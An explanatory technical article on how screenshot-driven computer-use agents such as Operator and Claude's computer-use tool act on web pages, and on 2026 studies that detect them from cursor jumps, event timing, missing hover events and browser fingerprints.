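# Behavioral signatures of screenshot-driven computer-use agents

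## How a screenshot-driven agent operates a web page

A screenshot-driven agent is an AI system that receives a web page mainly as an image and acts on it through cursor and keyboard commands, often aimed at pixel coordinates. People use such agents for everyday tasks, like booking a table or filling in a form. OpenAI made the design widely known in January 2025 with its product Operator. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes training Operator to use a computer the way a person does, by looking at the screen and using a cursor and keyboard.

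To a website, the agent only partly resembles a person. The site receives input events, which are the records a browser gives a page when a visitor moves the pointer, clicks, types or scrolls, but it never receives the screenshot the agent worked from. A person moving the pointer to a search box produces a long, slightly irregular series of events, while a command such as click(405, 157) may produce only a few. A behavioral signature is a pattern in a visitor's pointer, scroll, keyboard or timing data that points to a particular kind of visitor.

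### One cycle, step by step

The model takes in text and images and returns text, so it cannot operate a browser directly. A separate program, the harness, captures screenshots, passes them to the model and carries out the actions the model returns. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish instructions for developers building their own harness, and Google documents much the same loop for its Gemini models.

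OpenAI's current developer guide uses a small example, a page with a search field and the task of typing "penguin" into it. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the reference page for Claude's equivalent, fills in some of the details. One cycle goes like this:

1. The harness captures the screen as an image. Depending on the set-up, this is a whole desktop or only the viewport, the visible part of the page.
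2. It sends the image to the model, which also has the task and the earlier steps to work from. Large screenshots cost more to process, so a harness may shrink them first.
3. The model returns one or more structured actions. In the penguin example there are two, a left click at x = 405, y = 157 and then the text to type. The coordinates count pixels in the screenshot from its top left corner.
4. The harness translates each action into browser or operating-system input and runs the actions in order. If it shrank the screenshot, it scales the coordinates back up first.
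5. The harness gives the page time to respond where necessary. The model can also request a pause, of up to 300 seconds in Anthropic's version.
6. The harness captures the screen again and returns the new image. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting actions.

How long this takes depends heavily on inference latency, the time the model needs to process its input and return the next action.

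OpenAI's tool has nine actions: click, double-click, drag, move, scroll, keypress, type, wait and screenshot. Anthropic's has 17, mostly because it divides actions more finely, with separate commands for the right and middle mouse buttons, for pressing and releasing the left button, and for holding a key down. It also has a zoom command that lets the model view a region of the screen at full resolution when the text is too small to read. Four of Anthropic's 17 commands (screenshot, zoom, wait and the one that reports the cursor's position) send no input to the page, so a fair amount of an agent's activity appears to the site only as gaps between inputs.

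With the current tools, Claude can respond to a screenshot with a short sequence of actions instead of just one, as in the penguin example. The sequence might be a click, some typing and a screenshot request. The harness runs the whole batch before the model sees another screenshot, so a site would record a quick run of input, a gap, and another quick run.

The model's command also omits many details. "Type penguin" doesn't specify how long each key stays down or how much time passes between keys, so the harness determines both, sometimes by accident. In a companion set of recipes, OpenAI gives sample code for a Linux desktop that sends input through a utility called xdotool. The Ruby sample sets the delay between typed characters to zero, while the C# sample keeps xdotool's default. The same model returning the same command would therefore type with a different rhythm depending on which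 sample a developer had copied. The harness produces much of what looks like the agent's behavior, including the cursor jump, a change of pointer position with no recorded movement in between.

For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI now recommends code execution over the structured actions. The model writes a short program, which the harness runs, and the program can combine several actions with loops and conditions before it returns another screenshot. With PyAutoGUI, a Python library that moves the mouse and presses keys on a desktop, the agent still uses pixel coordinates. With Playwright, a library for controlling browsers, the program can also inspect the page's code, and when it does, the agent is no longer purely screenshot-driven.

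### What the page can record

A website collects input events by attaching listeners, small pieces of JavaScript that run whenever the browser reports an event of a given type. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, a controlled comparison of seven agents with human users, built their measurements on listeners of this kind. The events that matter most are these:

| Event | When the browser fires it | What a script can learn |
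|---|---|---|
| mousemove | The pointer changes position over the page | Coordinates, and so the path |
| mousedown, mouseup | A button goes down or comes up | Coordinates and which button |
| click | A press and release land on the same element | Coordinates and the element |
| wheel | A mouse wheel turns or two fingers slide on a trackpad | Direction and amount |
| scroll | The page, or a box within it, has moved for any reason | The new scroll position |
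| keydown, keyup | A key goes down or comes up | Which key, and any modifier such as Shift |
| paste | Someone pastes from the clipboard | The pasted content |
| "input" | A field's value changes through editing | The new value, often with the type of edit |
| change | An edit to a field is complete, for text usually on leaving the field | The final value |

Each event also has a timestamp, in milliseconds or finer, and the intervals between events are often more useful than the events themselves. The time from keydown to keyup shows how long a key was held. The times between successive keydowns give the typing rhythm. The inter-action gap is the longer interval between one visible action and the next.

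One action often produces several events. When a person types a letter into a text box, the page normally gets a keydown, an "input" event and a keyup. Pasting a sentence produces a paste event and a single "input" event. Scrolling with the mouse wheel produces both wheel and scroll events, while a script that scrolls the page produces a scroll event with no wheel event before it. A missing event can be as informative as an odd value, but it isn't proof, because people also scroll by dragging the scrollbar or pressing the space bar, and password managers fill in fields without any typing.

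Events also have an isTrusted property, which is true when the event came through the browser's own input path and false when a script on the page created it. Software outside the page can produce trusted events too, so this property alone can't reliably detect agents.

The page records only part of an agent's activity. It has no record of the screenshot, because the harness takes it through the browser's control interface or the operating system, outside the reach of the page's scripts. The user's prompt and the model's reasoning travel between the harness and the model provider without passing through the site. The page also receives no mouse events while the pointer is outside it, such as over the address bar or another window. If the page records no events for eight seconds, a person may have been reading, or a model may have been processing an image.

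### How this differs from a script

For decades, most automated visitors to websites have been scripts. A simple script for the penguin task would contain the name of the search field, the word to type and the order of the two steps. It would run the same way each time. If a cookie banner covered the field or the site's owner renamed it, the script would stop, or carry on and do something useless, unless its author had planned for that case.

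The agent picks its next action from the latest screenshot, so if a banner appears, the agent can click it like anything else on the page. In the *Operator System Card*, OpenAI credits reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with giving the model the ability to correct errors and adapt to unexpected events. Two runs of the same task may therefore take different routes. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), an account of the model behind Operator, reports some small trials, including a text-formatting task in an unfamiliar online editor that the model completed in four of ten attempts. OpenAI wrote that unfamiliar interfaces often led the model into trial and error. Models have improved enormously since, so that success rate is out of date, but a site can still record a wrong click followed by a correction, which a fixed script rarely produces.

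An agent's click often produces much the same page events as a script's click at the same point, because both use the same automation libraries. For example, the sample harness in OpenAI's guide passes the model's coordinates straight to Playwright's ordinary mouse-click function. A site therefore has to distinguish agents from scripts mainly by the order and timing of actions across a visit. Telling an agent from a person can be easier, since even a single pointer movement may differ.

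### Agents that read the page's code

Many products called "browser agents" do not work mainly from pixels, and this affects nearly every measurement in this field. Wang and colleagues sort agents by how the model receives the browser's state. DOM-based agents read the Document Object Model, the tree of elements a browser builds from a page's code. Vision-based agents work from screenshots, which Wang and colleagues describe as annotated, meaning that the harness has added marks to them. Hybrid agents combine the two. Even annotated screenshots can depend on the page's code, since a harness that labels every button usually has to find the buttons there first. According to OpenAI, Operator's model processed raw pixels.

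A common variant reads the accessibility tree, a pared-down version of the DOM that browsers prepare for screen readers. It lists each control by role and name. In Playwright's tools for agents, a snapshot of the page might contain a button named "Submit" with the reference e12, and the model sends a command to click e12. The model never gives a position, so the harness has to find the element.

Anthropic offers a hybrid alongside its screenshot tool. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives Claude both the accessibility tree and screenshots, and several of its commands have no counterpart in a purely visual agent:

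- One returns the page's text. Another lists elements outside the visible area. An agent using them can read to the bottom of a long article without scrolling, whereas a screenshot-driven agent has to scroll, and the page gets the events.
- One sets a form field's value directly, so a name can appear in a box with no keydown or keyup for any of its letters.
- One scrolls a chosen element into view, which can move the page a long way without any turn of a wheel.

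Anthropic advises developers to prefer element references where the accessibility tree is usable, and to use coordinates for things the tree does not describe, such as embedded video or interfaces drawn on a canvas. A hybrid agent has no single signature, because it can leave one kind of record on an ordinary checkout form and another on an online map.

Perceiving a page only as pixels leads to distinctive errors. OpenAI found that when Operator had to copy a long string such as an API key, it almost always read the characters off the screen instead of using copy and paste, and it made mistakes. A site would then receive a slightly wrong value where most people would have pasted the right one.

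For these reasons, claims about "AI agents" in general require care. Wang and colleagues report, among other quirks, form filling that shows up through change events. This fits software that sets values directly much better than software that presses keys. A detector that relied on this signal might work well against DOM-based agents but miss a screenshot-driven one completely.

### In the provider's cloud or the user's own browser

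Where the browser runs affects what a site can learn before the pointer moves. Operator ran in the cloud on an OpenAI machine, as does OpenAI's current equivalent. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser on a remote computer, with its own cookies and signed-in sessions and no access to the tabs, history or passwords on the user's device. A website therefore receives the network address and browser fingerprint of the remote computer, not those of the machine the customer normally uses. The fingerprint is the set of technical properties a browser reveals, such as screen size, fonts and reported system.

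Some cloud agents also identify themselves. In August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison examined the headers of a request from ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, and found a cryptographic signature naming chatgpt.com. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* confirms that the current cloud browser also signs its requests, using a scheme called Web Bot Auth. A site that checks the signature can identify the agent without behavioral data. However, the scheme is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues point out that a malicious operator can leave the signature off.

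Local agents are harder to distinguish from human visitors than cloud agents are. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes an extension that works inside the user's own Chrome. It uses one browser permission to read text on pages and another, named "debugger", to click, type and take screenshots. The debugger permission gives access to the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), the interface through which outside software controls a Chromium browser. Because the agent uses the user's own browser, the site receives that user's usual cookies, network address and fingerprint. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither the network address nor the browser's self-description separates such an agent from a human visitor. Behavioral signatures therefore matter more for local agents than for cloud ones, since behavior is most of what sites have left to distinguish them by.

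When developers build their own agents, the network identity of whoever runs the browser is visible to the sites Claude visits, as Anthropic notes. Anthropic's reference set-up for the screenshot tool is a Linux desktop on a virtual display, with Firefox among its applications. An unmodified copy would look to a site like a Linux user, and few shoppers use Linux.

In either arrangement, some of the input may come from the user. Operator asked the user to confirm sensitive steps such as entering login details. The current cloud browser lets the user take control when the agent gets stuck. With an extension, the user is at the same computer and can use the mouse too. One visit can therefore mix human and agent input, so a system that labels whole visits as one or the other will get some wrong, however good its signals are.

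### From Operator to ChatGPT Work

Anthropic was the first large AI company to offer computer use, announcing a public beta on 22 October 2024 in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). The tool was for developers, who had to supply the computer. OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, a finished product, but limited the research preview to Pro subscribers in the United States.

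Operator was a separate product for only a short time. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Can Complete Tasks For You* (2025). It combined Operator's handling of websites with OpenAI's deep research tool and ChatGPT, and ran on what OpenAI called its own virtual computer. Like Operator, it navigated pages using screenshots of a browser window. OpenAI later closed the Operator site.

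Agents also moved into browsers that people used themselves. OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, for macOS in October 2025. A May 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues studied Atlas alongside Perplexity's Comet, Anthropic's Chrome extension, Meta's Manus and two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern.

OpenAI then reorganized its whole line. According to its release notes, it introduced ChatGPT Work, a mode for longer tasks, on 9 July 2026. *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that OpenAI began winding down Atlas at the same time, and OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August as the date the browser would stop working. On 23 July, OpenAI also shut down computer-use-preview, the older model it had offered to developers, according to Browserless' *OpenAI Computer Use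 Integration*. ChatGPT agent is gone too, and its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, now directs users to ChatGPT Work.

In late 2026, several products fill Operator's role. ChatGPT Work has the cloud browser. The ChatGPT desktop app has a built-in browser that, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, keeps its own state. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* also describes plugins for controlling desktop apps and the user's regular Chrome. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 16 October that Work mode could act in tabs the user already had open. Anthropic offers Claude in Chrome on its paid plans, is adding a built-in browser to its desktop app, and still makes its screenshot tool available to developers.

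Few of these agents rely only on screenshots. Claude in Chrome takes screenshots and reads page text, and OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* lists both among the material that reaches its model. OpenAI's help page for the cloud browser describes reading pages, clicking and entering information, but doesn't specify whether the model works from images or page code. Since Operator, the trend has been towards agents that combine screenshots with page text or code, and towards agents that run on the user's own machine.

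The turnover also limits how well any measurement describes current agents. Two of the seven agents Wang and colleagues tested, Atlas and ChatGPT agent, were no longer available by late 2026. Their successors may use the same harness code or none of it.

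## Controlled studies comparing agents with people

Four research teams reported controlled tests in 2026 in which each team's best classifier used behavior to tell current AI agents from people with almost no mistakes. However, the classifiers had already been trained on every agent in the tests, and usually on the same tasks. When one team changed the task, the score from behavior alone fell from nearly 1 to between 0.63 and 0.80.

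In these studies, a classifier is a program that learns from recorded visits with known labels, such as "person" or "ChatGPT agent", and then labels new visits. Researchers usually report its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of targets the classifier finds). With several categories, they average the categories' scores, so confusing two agents with each other lowers the result, as does confusing an agent with a person.

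### People and agents on the same site

The largest comparison is FP-Agent, by Wang and colleagues. They built a website with three tasks: booking a flight through a multi-step form, shopping, and reading and answering a forum thread. Each visit had its own random page address, so the team knew who had produced each recording. Seven agents made about 1,000 visits each, spread across the tasks and the operating systems each agent supported. Some agents were screenshot-driven, some DOM-based and some hybrid, but the overall scores are not broken down by design. 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers for extra credit. They produced 546 sessions, although three rounds of the three tasks would give 504.

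The team computed 50 behavioral features from each session, such as the average time between keystrokes and the curvature of pointer paths, along with 418 browser fingerprint features. They trained on 80% of the sessions and tested on the rest. Behavioral features alone gave an F1 of 0.9994, or about one mistake in 1,500 test sessions. Browser fingerprints alone gave 0.82, and the two together gave a perfect score.

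The errors behind the 0.82 came mainly from Atlas, Browser Use and Claude's Chrome extension, which had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac, so the classifier could only guess among them. No student's fingerprint matched an agent's, but the students were using different computers from the agents. Wang and colleagues warn that people's and agents' fingerprints may well overlap in practice. The overlap could be close to complete for an extension running in the customer's own Chrome.

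Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, used a smaller sample and a stranger site, with seven pages that were mostly awkward on purpose. Two sign-up forms looked identical, but only one worked. One button appeared only while the pointer was over its panel, and a confirmation message arrived 1.5 to 3 seconds late. The paper dates from June, and its revised version covers fairly recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.

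Six agents went through the pages 30 times each. Kang and colleagues class ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Skyvern as primarily vision-based, although Skyvern also uses page elements. Browser Use is DOM-based, and AutoGen, an open-source framework, works from the accessibility tree. Thirty people did the same tasks on the researchers' laptop. Three conventional crawlers, which collect pages by following links, ran 30 sessions each.

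The team trained a separate classifier on each kind of evidence, holding out one run per visitor at a time for testing and training on the other 29. TLS features describe how a visitor opens an encrypted connection, and HTTP headers are lines of metadata that a browser sends with each request.

| Evidence | Accuracy, all visitors | F1 for people | F1 for Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request timing | 0.857 | 0.542 | 0.900 |
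| TLS | 0.767 | 0.966 | 0.000 |
| HTTP headers | 0.820 | 0.952 | 0.000 |
| Behavior (crawlers left out) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Request timing worked well overall but was worst at recognizing people. TLS and HTTP headers worked much better on people, which is unsurprising because all 30 used the same laptop. When the team removed features that might identify the machine or network, the TLS score for people fell from 0.966 to 0.836.

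The perfect behavioral score may come largely from page visits rather than pointer or keyboard activity. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last page, which had the late confirmation, in all 30 of their runs, while the human participants had instructions to complete all seven pages. The 108 behavioral features include which pages a visitor opened, so a classifier could have separated those four agents from people using page visits alone. Kang and colleagues repeated their test without the features that might reveal the machine, but they kept the ones that record page visits. Their 100% score therefore can't show how well pointer and keyboard data would have done alone.

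### New tasks and new people

A real site can't collect training examples of every agent on every page, so a classifier has to work on tasks outside its training data. Wang and colleagues checked this by training on two of their three tasks and testing on the third.

| Task left out of training | F1, behavior alone | F1, behavior and browser fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
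| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |

The score drops because the two tasks require different kinds of input. The flight form has many short fields, date pickers and menus, while the forum task requires one long reply. An agent's typing and scrolling figures therefore change from task to task even when its harness stays the same, and a classifier trained on one task will misclassify sessions from the other. It is less clear how much this would hurt a site that only wants to separate agents from people, because the score covers eight categories and some of the drop may come from confusing one agent with another.

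The combined score stayed high because browser fingerprints don't depend on the task. But the five local agents ran on a few of the researchers' own computers, which were used in both training and testing, so the classifier could partly have been recognizing those computers. A site couldn't rely on this to detect a local agent on a customer's laptop, so 0.93 is probably too high for local agents.

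*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) compares people, agents and ordinary bots, with a view to helping services admit agents while keeping out simple scripts. Xu and Li recorded 720 visits to a copy of a shopping site, where each visitor had to fill a cart with Wi-Fi adapters, a USB drive or wireless mice. Twelve people made 72 of the visits, six bot set-ups made 432 and three agents made 216. All three agents used models from the GPT-6.1 Sol family, but one read the DOM, one read the accessibility tree and one, Codex Computer Use, worked from screenshots.

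In each round, four kinds of classifier were trained on two of the shopping tasks with eight of the people, then tested on the third task with the other four people. All four classifiers labeled all 24 human test visits correctly. The only errors were between agents and bots, which is unsurprising because they share automation libraries. The best classifier made no errors, and the two weakest labeled 46 and 47 of the 360 bot visits as agents.

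These results don't necessarily contradict the drop that Wang and colleagues found, because Xu and Li's tasks, buying a mouse and buying a USB drive, are much more alike than booking a flight and writing a forum post. Xu and Li's classifiers also didn't have to tell one agent from another, and 12 of their 40 features describe the browser, including its window size and a flag that some automated browsers set. Behavior still contributed a good deal, since adding simple counts of clicks, inputs, scrolls and requests to the browser features raised the score by 16 to 24 percentage points. The test shows that a classifier can work on unfamiliar people and a closely related task, but a very different task remains a problem.

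### Detectors with only two categories

Many existing detectors sort visitors into people and bots, with no category for agents. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested how such detectors classify agents. They trained four kinds of detector on people and bots, then gave them 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome.

A small neural network misclassified 39.1% of the agent sessions as human. A transformer designed for tables of data misclassified 34.5%, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, misclassified 30.0%. The fourth detector, XGBoost, also uses decision trees but misclassified none.

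A two-class detector learns to separate the people from the bots in its training data. An agent may resemble neither group, so its classification depends on how the detector's boundary extends beyond that data. The two-class neural network and transformer gave agents an average bot probability of 0.63. Classifiers trained with a third class, containing examples of agents, had an F1 of 1.000 for agents in all 30 runs (three kinds of classifier, each on ten random splits of the data).

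Choudhary and colleagues call the gap structural, because two labels can't represent three kinds of visitor. XGBoost's result doesn't fit this explanation very well, because it shows that a detector with two categories can sometimes catch every agent. They attribute the result to coincidences such as missing scroll events and consider it brittle, which may be right.

The 39.1% figure is hard to apply to real websites because the bots in the training data were simulated. The team drew the bots' typing speeds, click durations and other traits from probability distributions. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the figure doesn't depend on the simulation, because the people and the agents were real. This is hard to accept, since the detectors learned their boundary from the simulated bots, and different bots would have produced a different boundary.

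The human data came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs using only the mouse, whereas Claude's ten tasks included filling in forms, logging in, scrolling and reading several Wikipedia pages. A classifier could therefore have learned to distinguish the tasks rather than Claude from people. To check for this, the team removed typing, scrolling and other features tied to the task. F1 for agents stayed at 1.000 with only nine features left.

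That check rules out the simplest version of the problem, in which any session with typing is classified as an agent's. But the remaining features also depend on the task. Someone solving a puzzle with the mouse moves it almost constantly, while the same person reading an article might not touch it for a minute. Choudhary and colleagues agree that future work should compare people and agents on matching tasks.

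It's also unclear whether the study concerns screenshot-driven agents. Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, and the paper doesn't state whether Claude received screenshots. The study excludes agents that send input through the operating system, as many pixel-based agents do. A screenshot-driven agent whose harness also uses Playwright might leave similar events, but the study doesn't establish that.

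A detector that catches every agent is useful only if it flags very few people. In one of the study's minor results, a classifier that used only the straightness of the pointer's path caught every agent because it labeled every visitor an agent. Only a third of its flags were correct.

### Which agent, and which model

A site that wants to admit one agent and block another can tell some agents apart without using behavior. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,383 visits by six agents of mixed designs, several ordinary automation tools, and people. They set up websites with different anti-bot defenses, asked the agents to fill in a short form, and collected only network and browser data. They then tested whether a classifier could identify the tool behind each visit or recognize that the visitor was a person.

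The classifier was 45% accurate with TLS data alone, 60% with IP data alone and 81% with both. Browser fingerprints gave 93% accuracy, and all the data combined gave 99%. Cloud agents were easier to identify than local ones. ChatGPT agent had a TLS fingerprint that no other tool shared, an unusual screen size of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. Wang and colleagues separately recorded the same screen size and core count. Local agents shared the user's network connection, and many also shared a TLS fingerprint with an ordinary browser, so the classifier had to rely mainly on the browser fingerprint.

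The 93% is noticeably better than the 0.82 that Wang and colleagues got from browser fingerprints. The choice of agents may explain part of the difference, since Fayolle and colleagues tested only two of the three agents that shared a fingerprint in the other study. They also recorded the state of browser permissions, such as access to notifications, which Browser Use mostly reported as denied.

The human comparison, however, consisted only of the researchers browsing by hand on two Linux machines with Chrome and Firefox. These agents differed from those two machines, but a site receives visits from many other kinds of computers, and some may look just as odd as an agent's.

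Behavior can help distinguish agents when network data can't. In the study by Kang and colleagues, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had almost identical network fingerprints, and classifiers using TLS or HTTP headers never identified Gemini correctly. The behavioral classifier separated all three. It also perfectly distinguished AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, which all ran on GPT-5.4-mini. The harness and the way each agent read the page were evidently enough to tell them apart.

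In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) instead kept the harness fixed and changed the model. They ran 14 models in a harness that supplied only screenshots, so every agent in the main experiment was screenshot-driven. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks, which involved answering questions on the live Wikipedia site and choosing products on the live Amazon site. A script on the pages recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and page changes, from which the team computed 41 features.

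Lugoloobi and colleagues' best classifier for identifying the model behind an agent reached an average F1 between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the set of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. F1 scores for individual models ranged from 0.45 to 0.97. Timing contributed most of the signal. The study included no people because the researchers assumed that the site had already identified the visitor as an agent. They treat the result as a security risk, since a hostile site that recognizes the model could choose an attack known to work on it.

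Here too, the scores depended heavily on the task. The team had two sets of Wikipedia questions and two sets of Amazon tasks. When they trained the classifier on one set and tested it on the other from the same website, average F1 fell to between 0.41 and 0.56. The worst case was Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. On one set of Wikipedia questions, the classifier identified it with an F1 of 0.97 after training on that set, but only 0.02 after training on the other.

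A model is unlikely to change its habits so completely between two sets of questions on one site. The classifier may have learned how each batch ran, such as how quickly the server responded that day. Training on several sets of tasks from the same website brought the scores back up.

Changing the harness lowered the classifier's performance even more. The team repeated the experiment with Browser Use, which gives the model both screenshots and page text, and a classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on the other. Training on examples from both raised its score to between 0.74 and 0.81. Kang and colleagues perfectly separated three agents running on one model, which fits this result. The two studies used different tasks and features, so the comparison is rough, but both suggest that much of an agent's signature comes from its harness.

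### How early in a visit

Most of these scores come from complete sessions, and by the end of a session an agent may already have bought the tickets. Wang and colleagues repeated their test using only the first 5 seconds after the visitor's first recorded action, then the first 10, and so on up to 180. Scores based on behavior alone stopped improving after about three minutes, while scores that also used browser fingerprints leveled off after about one minute.

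Wang and colleagues conclude that real-time detection is feasible after a short period of observation. But most of the agents finished their tasks within three minutes, so detection based on behavior alone reached its best score at about the time the agent was leaving. The one-minute result is more useful, although it includes the fingerprints of the lab's computers.

Kang and colleagues measured progress by the number of requests the site had received. Request timing was nearly useless at first, with F1 staying around 0.3 over the first 30 requests, compared with 0.85 on complete sessions, because there were too few intervals to establish a rhythm. HTTP headers and TLS data did best at the start because they arrive before the visitor has done anything on the page. Identification based on behavior then improved faster than identification based on either. With everything combined, F1 passed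 0.6 after three requests, well above guessing but still low enough to mean many wrong decisions. Kang and colleagues suggest that a site could first show a page with nothing sensitive on it, then choose what to show next once it has identified the visitor.

Identifying the model takes longer. In the screenshot-only tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues, average F1 was 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, compared with 0.75 for complete visits. Each key press counted as an event, so typing a single search term could use up the first ten.

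### Limits the studies share

The most serious limit is that the classifiers were tested on agents they had been trained on. FP-Agent assigns every visitor to one of eight categories, seven for known agents and one for people, so it would misclassify a new agent as one of those seven or as a person. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the differences between agents and people may carry over to new agents. This is plausible because the differences are so large, but they didn't test it.

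Lugoloobi and colleagues ran a related test. They trained the classifier with one model left out at a time and measured how well it could tell that the omitted model's visits were unfamiliar, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.6, and the best result was 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks, even though it was one of the easiest models to identify when the classifier had trained on it.

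None of the studies comparing agents with people trained a classifier on some agents and then tested whether it could distinguish an unfamiliar agent from a person. Websites face this problem whenever a company releases a new agent. The closest test is the two-class experiment by Choudhary and colleagues, in which the only bots in the training data were simulated. Results ranged from catching every agent to missing 39.1% of them.

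Almost all the tasks were short errands with clear instructions, and people given an errand probably move through a site more directly than people browsing casually. Every session came from either a person or an agent, so none of the studies tested visits involving both.

The studies' human samples were small and unrepresentative: students at one university, 30 people on one laptop, 12 people from one institute, and a set of CAPTCHA solvers. None reports separate results for people who use screen readers or navigate by keyboard. These people may produce very few pointer events, so a detector could easily mistake them for agents.

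Small samples also can't establish a low rate of false alarms. Xu and Li tested their classifiers on 24 human visits, Kang and colleagues on 30, and Wang and colleagues on about 110. At 95% confidence, a classifier that raises no false alarms on 24 visits could still wrongly flag up to 12% of human visits. The limit is about 10% for 30 visits and about 3% for 110. Even at 3%, a shop with a million human visits a month would wrongly flag 30,000 of them.

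## Cursor jumps, missing hover and synthetic input events

A person has to move the pointer to a button before clicking it, and the page receives a record of that movement. When an agent clicks, the pointer usually appears on the button in a single step. This cursor jump helps explain why the classifiers in the controlled studies separated agents from people so easily.

A command such as click(405, 157) specifies only where to click, so the page receives no cursor path unless the harness generates one.

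### Three routes from a command to an event

All of an agent's input events are synthetic, meaning software produces them rather than a physical mouse, keyboard or touchscreen. Software can deliver a click to a page in three main ways.

A script running in the page can call an element's click() method, or build an event object and send it to the element. The page's click handlers then run much as they would for a real click, but the browser sets isTrusted to false on these events, and the script can't change it. The click() method also produces no mousemove, mousedown or mouseup events. Browser extensions can act on a page in much the same way. Choudhary and colleagues mention an agent, rtrvr.ai, that works through the DOM and deliberately avoids CDP.

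With CDP, a program outside the page sends the browser an Input.dispatchMouseEvent command with an event type and a position. The browser finds the element at that position and creates the page's events itself, so they are trusted. Playwright controls Chromium through CDP, and its mouse-click function moves to the point, presses and releases. The visible cursor doesn't move, because the input starts inside the browser. If someone moves the mouse while an extension is working in their Chrome, the page can therefore receive positions from the mouse and the extension in turn.

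The last route goes through the operating system. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* suggests a browser automation library for a quick prototype and operating-system input for a fuller desktop. In OpenAI's sample code for a Linux desktop, a click becomes one xdotool command that moves the pointer to the coordinates and clicks. The operating system passes this input to the browser as it would input from a real mouse, and the browser marks the resulting events as trusted.

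| Route | Example | isTrusted | What the page gets for one click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page script | An element's click() method | false | click |
| CDP | Playwright's mouse-click function | true | mousemove, mousedown, mouseup, click |
| Operating system | xdotool or PyAutoGUI | true | mousemove, mousedown, mouseup, click |

Checking isTrusted therefore exposes agents that use page scripts and misses the rest, which include most of the agents in the controlled studies.

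Untrusted events aren't proof of an agent either. Some password managers fill in fields with scripts, and many sites call click() in their own code, for example to open a file chooser when the visitor presses a custom upload button.

Even researchers can blur the distinction between the routes. Choudhary and colleagues describe their agent's clicks as calls to element.click() in the DOM, but they also report that Playwright produces trusted events. The browser's own click() method produces untrusted events, so they may mean Playwright's method of the same name, which goes through CDP. This ambiguity affects their explanation of where the event counts come from, but not the counts themselves.

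### Why the pointer jumps

A physical mouse reports small displacements, often 125 times a second or more. The operating system adds each displacement to the pointer's position, and the browser passes the latest position to the page, typically once per screen refresh. The page receives a series of positions that lie close together, because a hand can't move the pointer across the screen without passing through the points in between.

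xdotool and CDP can both move the pointer to any position on the screen in one step, so the browser reports one mousemove and then the press and release. Anthropic's left_click command has an optional coordinate, and without one the click happens wherever the pointer already is, possibly with no mousemove at all.

A harness could move the cursor through intermediate points instead of jumping to the target. Playwright's move function has a setting for the number of steps, and PyAutoGUI's has one for the duration. But the defaults are one step and zero seconds, and most developers have little reason to change them, since the button works the same either way and a gradual movement takes longer.

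The model rarely supplies a cursor path. Google's *Computer use* describes a response containing a suggested action, such as a click, scroll or keystroke. Dragging is a partial exception because OpenAI's drag action contains a list of points, and the sample harness moves the cursor to each in turn with the button held down. A drag through five points would still produce only about five cursor positions, compared with dozens for a drag by hand.

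The missing path also affects hover events. When the element under the pointer changes, the browser sends mouseout and mouseleave events to the old element and mouseover and mouseenter events to the new one. A person moving from the top of a shop's page to a button near the bottom may unintentionally cross a menu, two product pictures and an advertisement, each of which can light up or open a preview. When an agent's pointer jumps the same distance, only the elements where it starts and ends receive these events.

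The agent can still hover deliberately. Anthropic's mouse_move command moves the pointer without clicking, and Anthropic gives hovering as an example of its use. So a single hover doesn't prove that a visitor is human. Agents lack incidental hovering, which a site has to judge over several movements.

Scrolling can also make the pointer jump. OpenAI's Linux sample moves the pointer to the coordinates in the scroll command before it scrolls, so the page may record a single mousemove with no click after it.

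### A click in two event logs

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The target is the search box from the penguin task, and the pointer starts at (405, 557), 400 pixels below it. The person takes 0.6 seconds to move the pointer to the box, and the browser samples its position 60 times a second.

```
PERSON
  17 ms   mousemove   (405, 556)
  33 ms   mousemove   (406, 554)
          33 more mousemove events
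 600 ms   mousemove   (398, 161)
 720 ms   mousedown   (398, 161)
 825 ms   mouseup     (398, 161)
 825 ms   click       (398, 161)

AGENT
   0 ms   mousemove   (405, 157)
   1 ms   mousedown   (405, 157)
   2 ms   mouseup     (405, 157)
   2 ms   click       (405, 157)
```

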